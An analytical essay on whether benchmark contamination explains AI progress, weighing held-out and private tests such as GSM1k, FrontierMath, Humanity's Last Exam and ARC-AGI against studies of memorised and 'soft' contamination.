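# Held-out and private AI benchmarks as tests of the contamination objection

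## The contamination objection and the argument from hidden tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure what an AI system can do. Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble school exams. They contain hundreds or thousands of problems in mathematics, programming or biology, and the score is the percentage that the model gets right. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide the content of a benchmark into the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining the marks into one score.

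AI systems have often passed benchmarks years before forecasters expected, which some people take as a sign that forecasters underestimate AI. According to the contamination objection, these early successes do not show this, because contamination makes benchmark scores overstate ability. Contamination means that a test's questions or answers, or close copies of them, were in the material a model learned from. One way to check the objection is to give models questions they cannot have seen. ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam use questions designed so that models could not answer them from memory, and at least some of those questions were kept unpublished.

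### How test questions get into training data

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Alibaba's Qwen models were pretrained on up to 36 trillion tokens. In the second stage, tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller body of chosen material. This can include example questions with good answers and problems whose answers a program can check. For those problems, the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the training makes rewarded responses more likely.

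A model learns from the training set and is examined on the test set. Developers are supposed to keep the two apart, for the same reason that teachers don't hand out the exam beforehand, but this is hard with so much data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that test questions can get into training data. Web crawlers can pick up the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions can contain the same problems in other words. Tuning sets can include questions that resemble the benchmark's, and some developers add test questions on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard.

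Removing the questions is not easy either, since people quickly copy a new benchmark across repositories, forums and derived datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Even an unpublished question is not entirely safe, because many commercial models run only on their developers' servers. A tester has to send each question there, and Truong and colleagues note that the company could log it.

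### The MATH benchmark and its forecasters

MATH was one of the earlier benchmarks to be saturated. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 12,500 American competition problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The language models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in model size and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, while the largest they tested had 175 billion, or roughly 10¹¹. They concluded that bigger models alone would not be enough and that the field needed new algorithms.

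In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped to build MATH, opened a forecasting contest on it with prize money. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted a best score of 12.7% for June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% for 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. On June 30, 2022, Google published a score of 50.3% for a model called Minerva, about three years earlier than forecast. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, found that the forecasters had given almost no chance to a score so high.

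Forecasters with a good record also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid a second group, Samotsvety, to forecast the 2026 score, and they gave roughly a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) reports that Steinhardt and the experts Steinhardt talked to had underestimated progress too. The best score by January 1, 2025 was 94.8%, the figure that settled the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

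In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started with PaLM, an existing Google model that scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on scientific preprints and web pages with mathematical content, which raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on more mathematics, much of it from the web. Many of MATH's problems are on a public website that Hendrycks and colleagues name in their own paper, so people understandably suspected contamination.

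*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) warns that models may get artificially high scores on MATH and several similar benchmarks by memorising the answers, because the problems were taken from the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the same point about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, but none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised OpenAI's check for contamination, which looked for matching strings of 50 characters and would miss a problem with the names and numbers changed.

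AI companies now raise the contamination objection themselves. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 programming tasks because every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some of the tasks. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, argue from cases like this in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that contamination "can rarely be ruled out", which weakens any inference from a score to an ability.

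Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether contamination produced Minerva's score. They took 100 problems that a smaller Minerva had solved with high confidence, searched their mathematical web pages for them, and read the 250 closest matches by hand; none contained the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems the model had solved, and its accuracy showed no clear bias towards the originals. These checks are limited, because the search left out the general text that PaLM had learned from and twenty problems is a small sample. But Minerva also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam. The paper's sample question comes from the May 2022 sitting, only a month before Google published, so that exam would have had very little time to get into any training data.

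There is evidence of contamination for some later models. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each problem in a 500-question portion of MATH, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. It completed none on a newer test. The same benchmark can therefore be a fair test for one model and contaminated for another, and the surprising results of 2022 are more reliable than a MATH score from 2025.

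### Three tests that are harder to memorise

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that began in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces the puzzles with small games that the player must play without being told the rules or the goal.

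FrontierMath is a collection of new, unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI compiled with more than 70 mathematicians. The problems go far beyond school competitions. *Thinking Machines* (2025) explains that Epoch AI set up strict data protection to prevent contamination.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues rejected any question that leading models could already answer. They published the 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set to check whether models do better on the public ones.

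### The argument in numbered steps

The case against the contamination objection goes as follows.

(1) If contamination produced the gains on benchmarks, scores should collapse on questions that the models cannot have seen.

(2) The models cannot have seen the questions in ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

(3) Scores on these tests rose quickly all the same.

(4) The rise came from the models, and not from the way people built or ran the tests.

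Conclusion: contamination does not explain most of the progress.

Many people then take a further step:

(5) A high score on unseen questions shows that a model is capable in general.

Both sides should accept premise 1. Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail when developers keep test data out of training and keep renewing it, because models cannot cope with material they have not learned. The hidden tests are therefore a fair test of the sceptics' view as well.

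Contamination can account for only part of a score, however, so the word "collapse" is too blunt. A better measure is the contamination gap, which is a model's score on questions its developer could have seen minus its score on equally hard questions the developer could not have seen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best score on a public benchmark rises from 10% to 80%, and that the newest model, which scored the 80%, gets 60% on equally hard hidden questions. Its gap is 20 points. If the older model had no gap, contamination explains 20 of the 70 points of progress, and the other 50 are real.

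A low score on a new test may just mean that the test is difficult, so it supports the contamination objection only if the old and new tests are equally hard. Landgrebe and Smith compare scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with scores of about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer programming test, and call the contrast striking, though they grant that the newer tasks are longer and harder. Scores on the published part of SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

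A question that a model has never seen may still be of a familiar kind. A developer could have a model generate millions of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI and train it on the ones it solves, without ever seeing a hidden puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Whether this should count as contamination depends partly on how the term is defined, and the answer affects how much premise 1 can prove.

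Premise 2 is a factual claim that has to be checked separately for each test. It is false for the 2,500 published questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so the argument there has to rest on the private set or on the models' training cutoff dates. It is doubtful for FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. If premise 2 is false for a test, the speed of the rise in premise 3 is not evidence either way about contamination on that test.

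Premise 4 is the easiest one to overlook. Google raised Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3% without changing the model, only by letting it answer each question 64 times. The questions can also make scores misleading. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, because some checks reject correct programs and others pass unfinished ones. At most about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include many passes on broken tasks. And when organisers keep only the questions that current models fail, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam, the first scores will be low whatever the models can do.

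Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about progress as a whole, and contamination could still have inflated individual scores. For example, a model could have memorised half the problems in MATH and still have solved FrontierMath problems it had never seen.

### False scores, and true scores that mean little

Sceptics about benchmarks make two charges that are easy to confuse. The first is that the score is false because the model had seen the questions. A model that got 80% this way would get much less on other questions of the same kind. The second is that the model really can answer such questions, but that this is weak evidence of what it can do elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor made both charges against GPT-4 and thought the second was the deeper problem. GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and they replied that a lawyer's job isn't to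 answer bar exam questions all day. In technical terms, the second charge is that the test lacks construct validity, which means it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

The two charges need different evidence. Questions that the model has not seen are enough to answer the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the only way to be sure of avoiding contamination is to write fresh exams each time or keep the questions entirely private. Secrecy does not answer the second charge, because a hidden bar exam has the same kind of questions as a public one. Premises 1 to 4 therefore concern the first charge, and the second applies at step 5. Neither charge, if it succeeds, shows that models lack the ability in question. Landgrebe and Smith are clear that a compromised test cannot establish that an ability is present, but does not show that it is absent.

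The difference also matters for judging the forecasters on Hypermind, who predicted a score on MATH, not whether AI would be useful to mathematicians. If the 50.3% came from leaked problems, their mistake was at most about how much would leak. If the score was real, they underestimated how well models would do on competition problems, and that holds even if such problems turn out to be a poor guide to anything else.

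One can reject the first charge and accept the second, and the ARC Prize Foundation comes close to doing so. It says that recent models have some real ability to reason about new problems, and that its puzzles detected this ability when it emerged. It also says that these models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, and that they fall short of general intelligence.

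## What counts as contamination, and how large its effect is

According to premise 1, if contamination produced the benchmark gains, scores should collapse on unseen questions. How far they should fall depends on what the model saw beforehand. A student who stole a copy of the exam will do badly on a different one, but a student who worked through a thousand practice questions may do fine.

### Four kinds of preparation

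GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, a man writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624. Training could have prepared a model for this question in four ways.

A model's training data might contain a verbatim copy of a test question, including its numbers. If the model has memorised the copy, it can answer 624 without doing any arithmetic.

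The data might contain a reworded copy, in which a nurse fills in a three-page form for two patients twice a week. The calculation and the answer are the same, but a search for matching text would miss the copy.

The model might have trained on thousands of other word problems of the same type, each needing a few steps of arithmetic on everyday quantities, but none equivalent to the one about the letters.

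The model might instead have learned the subject from textbooks and web pages that explain multiplication and mention that a year has 52 weeks.

Everyone counts verbatim copies of test questions as contamination, and Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, call training on them the worst kind. The case for counting reworded copies is nearly as strong. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it compared the problem to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. The students might not memorise the answers, but they would still do better than students who hadn't seen them.

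People disagree much more about whether practice on similar questions counts as contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a hypothetical model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second may get by on something like muscle memory. The guide therefore treats the presence of a benchmark's official training examples in pretraining data as a mild form of contamination. Others reply that practice simply makes a model better. Some of them think developers should include every common task in the training data, which would make a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks matter less.

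The word "contamination" is best kept for training on copies of test questions, verbatim or reworded. Practice on similar problems is better treated as a separate explanation of a high score. MATH came with its own training problems, so a definition that included practice would count a model as contaminated for using them as intended. Hidden questions can expose a model that has only memorised copies, but not one that has practised, because they are of the type it practised on.

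*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that models working as agents can come across answers during the test as well as in training, for instance through a web search. It adds that a private test set prevents only one of the ways a score can be inflated.

### A formula for the gap

The contamination gap, G, is

G = S(seen) − S(unseen)

where the two terms are the model's percentage scores on questions its developer could and could not have seen.

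The two sets should be equally hard, but in practice they never quite are. If a model with clean training data would score D points lower on the unseen set, the measured difference is G + D, where G is the effect of contamination. One way to estimate D is to test an older model that cannot have seen either set. For example, if the old model dropped by 5 points and the new one by 13, the estimate of G would be 8 points. The subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one of them is much stronger.

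If an older and a newer model have the same gap, contamination explains none of the progress between them.

### GSM1k

The most direct way to measure the gap is to write a new test that closely matches an existing one and keep it private. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They called the new test GSM1k.

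To build GSM1k, researchers asked people to write new problems without help from language models, and showed each writer three GSM8K problems of the right length as a guide. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded every problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with bigger numbers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

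The team also checked that GSM1k matched GSM8K. It showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and paid them for finding the odd one out. They found it 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old could solve very few problems in either.

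The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do the arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so exposure to GSM8K could explain only about a tenth of its original score.

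The leading models may have had no gap because their developers cleaned the training data better, or because the models were good enough not to need the leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues preferred the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a gap of zero doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

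Zhang and colleagues also estimated how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions, since a high likelihood is a sign that the model has seen them. Models with higher likelihoods tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd, a model tuned on step-by-step mathematics, had one of the largest gaps but showed little sign of having memorised the questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their published training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked questions were probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

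*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the same gap could also arise because GSM1k is harder in some way nobody matched, or because models have adapted to GSM8K's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee that GSM1k was new to every model. These are fair points, though the human solving times are evidence against GSM1k being harder. GSM1k no longer works as a hidden test, since anyone can now download Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset from Hugging Face.

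### Memorised solutions

The GSM1k study compared finished models whose training data was mostly secret, whereas Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, contaminated models on purpose. Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly used multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick the right option. They used MATH, where a model has to write out a solution that may run to almost 2,000 tokens and can make a mistake at any token.

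The team trained dozens of small models from scratch, ranging from 34 million to 344 million parameters. It mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into each model's training text. Up to about 10 copies made almost no difference to accuracy, but at around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to the maximum.

The team then made two new versions of the questions, one changing only the wording and the other only the numbers. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Premise 1 predicts this collapse, which happened because the contaminated models had memorised the solutions and learned no mathematics from them.

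Long solutions were harder to recite. In the simplest case, the chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is about

P ≈ e^(−E × T)

where E measures how unsure the model is at each token. If E is 0.01, the model recites a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. With enough copies, E falls almost to zero and the model can recite long solutions too. Recitation also broke down when the team made the models choose their tokens more randomly. A setting that roughly halved the accuracy of lightly contaminated models cut that of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

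The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, a larger share than any company would give a single benchmark by accident. Extra training on fresh text also weakened the effect. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest model here was tiny compared with commercial ones, so we can't infer from this experiment how many copies a commercial model would need for a similar gain.

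If the team's trend lines hold, training on one copy of the MATH test made its solutions easier for almost all the models to predict than any amount of clean training would have. But the copy did not raise their accuracy. A model can therefore show clear signs of having seen a test without scoring any higher on it.

### Signs of exposure and lost points

Much of the newest evidence concerns signs of exposure. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looked for signs that four small open models had memorised GSM8K. On its memorisation scale, Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1%, while an older comparison model scored 1.3%. After a small change to the problems' wording, every model scored 0.0%. The models had very probably seen the original wording, but we can't subtract the 78.1% from Falcon3's GSM8K accuracy to get its real ability.

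In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some models could reproduce complete test questions with their answers straight after pretraining. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction is harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised.

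Measuring how much contamination raises scores requires new questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models on original questions, reworded versions, and equivalent unpublished questions. Contamination raised the scores but rarely changed the order of the models. People choosing between models can therefore still mostly rely on the rankings, but the inflation matters for the argument about forecasters because they predicted a score rather than a ranking.

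*GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, has a public and a private half. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public half. This is reassuring about individual models, but an advantage shared equally by all of them would not lower the correlation.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) states a strong form of the objection, that contamination makes scores systematically too high, so that apparent progress differs from real progress. There is good evidence that contamination inflates scores, but how much of the progress is false is a separate question. The largest gap on GSM1k was about 8 points, and the leading models had almost none, whereas the best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 94.8%. The two tests differ, and some models' MATH scores are probably inflated by more than 8 points,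 but gaps of the size found on GSM1k could not explain most of the rise on MATH.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

A small gap between a model's scores on public and held-out questions is enough to reject the contamination objection only if copies of benchmark questions in the training data help the model with those questions and no others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that copies often help with other questions too.

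They studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data, and searched about 260 gigabytes of that data, made up of all the tuning data and a random 1% of the pretraining text. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test question, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of the training texts and had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each one was a duplicate. The definition of a duplicate covered more than rewordings, since a text counted if it set the same task, set a more general task that included it, or supplied the idea needed to solve it.

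Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces. The tuning data also contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a mistake that the Olmo team has since fixed. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories.

These shares depend on how reliable the judge was. Spiesberger and colleagues checked 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With hundreds of candidates for each question, an error rate that high would wrongly flag almost every question, so they had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the flagged pairs again. The MBPP result looks reliable, because about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, far more than errors could produce. The true shares may well be higher,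 because the judge also missed some real duplicates and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining text.

The usual filters would have caught few of these duplicates. OpenAI's 50-character check for GPT-4, which Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised, would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together would have removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

The team then measured how duplicates affect scores. It split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, along with worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. It then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related control benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where the team tried several kinds of reworded copy, the table shows the kind that led to the highest score on the seen half.

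| Test and training material | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworded copies | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded copies | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
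| MBPP, reworded copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The most important result, in the first row, is that training on exact copies of half of MuSR raised the score on the unseen half by 21 points. A tester who compared the two halves would have measured a contamination gap of 0.6 points and concluded that the copies had made no difference. The MBPP results fit premise 1 better. Exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, a gap of about 14.

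Training on texts that were similar to the test questions but not duplicates of them did not help in the same way. It barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at unseen questions from the same benchmark but usually not at related benchmarks. The evidence for improvement within a benchmark is much better than the evidence that it doesn't extend to related ones. The control for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, so the model may have been too weak for any improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that is unrelated to ARC-AGI and has little to do with logic puzzles. The best-matched control was HumanEval, which, like MBPP, is a set of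 short programming tasks, and the model's score on it rose by almost 12 points after training on reworded copies of MBPP. The researchers call the flat control scores weak evidence, and it remains unclear how narrow the learning was.

They also tested a more realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 40% of the 0.1% of training examples closest to a given test question duplicate it, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They then tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. Compared with models tuned on clean data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the questions and 13 to 17 points higher on the seen half. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model's score on the unseen half fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. The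 number of copies per question was realistic, but together the copies made up 5% of the tuning data, which is a lot for one narrow kind of puzzle. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Unlike the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, these models learned something general from their copies. The most likely reason is that the larger models could already reason to some extent and had worked solutions to learn from. A better teacher model led to larger gains, which suggests that they learned a method and not just answers.

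Premise 1 therefore needs narrower wording. If models have memorised particular answers, their scores should collapse on unseen questions, but if the copies have taught them how to handle that type of question, their scores on a hidden set of the same type will stay high. Hidden questions rule out memorised answers, but not heavy practice, whether from copies or from ordinary exercises. The same limit applies to comparing the FrontierMath problems OpenAI could see with those it could not, since both groups are of the same type. Practice could help more on ARC-AGI's puzzles than on Humanity's Last Exam, because the exam covers so many subjects.

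Even so, a model that has learned a method from copies can answer the hidden questions. Its score is accurate, though how much the score means remains in doubt. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly warn against reading their study as a debunking of benchmark gains, which they think are real but partly shallow.

### ExploitBench before and after June 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI made this kind of comparison on its own leading model, GPT-6 Astra. It used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all reported in 2024 or later. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on that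 version.

Contamination may explain the 61-point drop, since the flaws in the original test had been public for longer and Astra had more chance to learn about them during training. But the new cases may also be harder. They are all high-severity flaws, and a model has to gain full control over the program's execution in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* warns that some of the 20 may not allow this, in which case a score of 100% would be impossible.

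The scores of the predecessor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, help to separate the two explanations. Sol scored 78.5% on the original. OpenAI's table gives 5.5% for the new version, but that figure is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, according to a footnote. The fairer figure is the 11.5% also reported in the footnote, which Sol reached at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

| | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version | Drop |
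|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% | 61.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% | 67.0 points |

Both models' scores dropped by about the same amount. If Astra's perfect score came from unusually heavy exposure to the old cases, its drop should have been much larger than Sol's, but it was slightly smaller. The 61 points must therefore come mostly from something that affected both models. The new cases could be harder, or both models could have learned about the old flaws.

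The comparison is less exact because the original test gives partial credit, with 16 steps for each flaw, while the new one counts only full success. These two ways of scoring can give very different results. In results The Decoder reported in May 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of 16 steps (34%) but fully succeeded on only 2 of the 41 flaws (5%). If Sol's 78.5% is an average of this kind, its rate of full success on the original test was probably lower, so its real drop was probably smaller than 67 points. Astra's 100% doesn't have this problem, because a perfect score means full success every time.

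The improvement from Sol to Astra is easier to judge than the drop in scores. Contamination may have helped Astra reach 100% on the original version, but it does not explain why Astra is better than Sol. Astra led by 21.5 points on the original and by 27.5 on the new version, where it succeeded more than three times as often as Sol. During the new test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about, which it can't have memorised.

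## How secret the ARC-AGI puzzles are

Premise 2 is that the models cannot have seen the questions. ARC-AGI contains some puzzles that anyone can download, some that companies receive only while their models take the test, and some that no company receives. Whether the premise holds depends on which set of puzzles a score comes from.

### The puzzles and the reason for their design

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same kind of puzzle, called a task. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reproduces an easy one. Its grids come in pairs, and each grid is nine by nine squares, with a few coloured dots on a black background. In the second grid of each pair, every red dot has gained a yellow square at each of its four corners, and every blue dot has gained an orange square on each of its four sides. Dots of other colours don't change.

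A language model usually gets the grids as rows of digits, with a different digit for each of the ten colours. Its answer has to match every square of the correct grid, which can have up to 900 squares, so guessing is very unlikely to work even with the two attempts the rules allow.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the puzzles in 2019, defined general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and solve problems one has not prepared for. A test of facts can't measure that ability, because a model may have already learned the facts. Chollet therefore gave every task its own rule, so remembering a rule about red and blue dots doesn't help with another task, such as counting shapes or completing a pattern.

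The tasks also need no language or specialist knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the tasks assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which children typically acquire before the age of four. It includes simple arithmetic, the idea that the world consists of objects, and basic spatial notions such as whether one thing is inside another.

People find the tasks easy. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and at least two members of the public have solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. Language models did very badly on the tasks for years. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), although hundreds of tasks had been on the web since 2019. Publishing those tasks was not enough to make a model good at the hidden ones.

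### Who can see which tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the tests. It divides the tasks into four sets.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who has the questions | Where the models run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone | Anywhere |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone | Anywhere |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies during a test | Mostly on the companies' servers |
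| Private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | On offline machines |

The two public sets come with their answers. Nothing prevents a company from training on them, so premise 2 is false for both. For example, *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a method using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.8% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It warns that these tasks may have been in the pretraining data of Gemini and of the models used by rival methods.

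ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so the models' developers receive each puzzle's example pairs and test grid and could log them. The developers do not receive the correct answers.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are easy for people, so withholding the answers is a weak obstacle to cheating, though it would be a serious one on a test of research mathematics. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that it had paid people about $5 per task to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. At that rate, a company that had logged all 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 could buy the answers for about $600.

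The protection therefore has to come from ARC Prize's agreements with the companies. ARC Prize's official testing policy requires every model provider to accept zero data retention, meaning the provider may not store the questions after the model has answered them. ARC Prize also turns off web search, since a model's search queries could put the puzzles on the web. It tells companies not to use repeated evaluations to improve a model. If ARC Prize finds that a company has targeted the hidden tasks, it can delete that company's results and ban the company permanently.

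To take part, a commercial provider must also earn more than $10 million a month from its service, because a company earning that much from customers has a reason to build models that are good at more than coloured-grid puzzles. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but under the policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what ARC Prize publishes.

These measures make deliberate cheating risky and accidental leaks less likely, but ARC Prize can't search a company's servers to check whether the company kept its promise. ARC Prize acknowledges in its policy that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version roughly once a year, so that the most important scores come from puzzles that companies have had little time to collect.

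### Comparing public and semi-private scores

ARC Prize also compares a model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks to check for contamination. Because the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are easier, it allows the public score to be up to 10 points higher. The preview version of OpenAI's o3 that ARC Prize tested in 2024 scored about 7 points higher on the public tasks at its cheaper setting, which is within that range.

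The public and semi-private sets in ARC-AGI-2 are much closer in difficulty. For ARC Prize to verify an outside developer's score, the results on the two sets must now agree to within 3 points. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones for a solver that calls commercial models. Land suggests three reasons for the difference. The solver may have done slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI's servers were unreliable during the official run, and the zero-retention mode prevented the models from calling tools. The difference could also be due to chance, since 3 points on a set of 120 tasks is about four tasks.

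A model that had memorised the public evaluation tasks should score far higher on them than on the semi-private ones, and Land's solver did not. Comparing the two scores is a much worse way to detect a leak of the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize treats a shrinking gap between the scores as a possible warning of such a leak, but on ARC-AGI-2 the gap should be close to zero from the start. The gap will also shrink on any version as both scores approach 100%.

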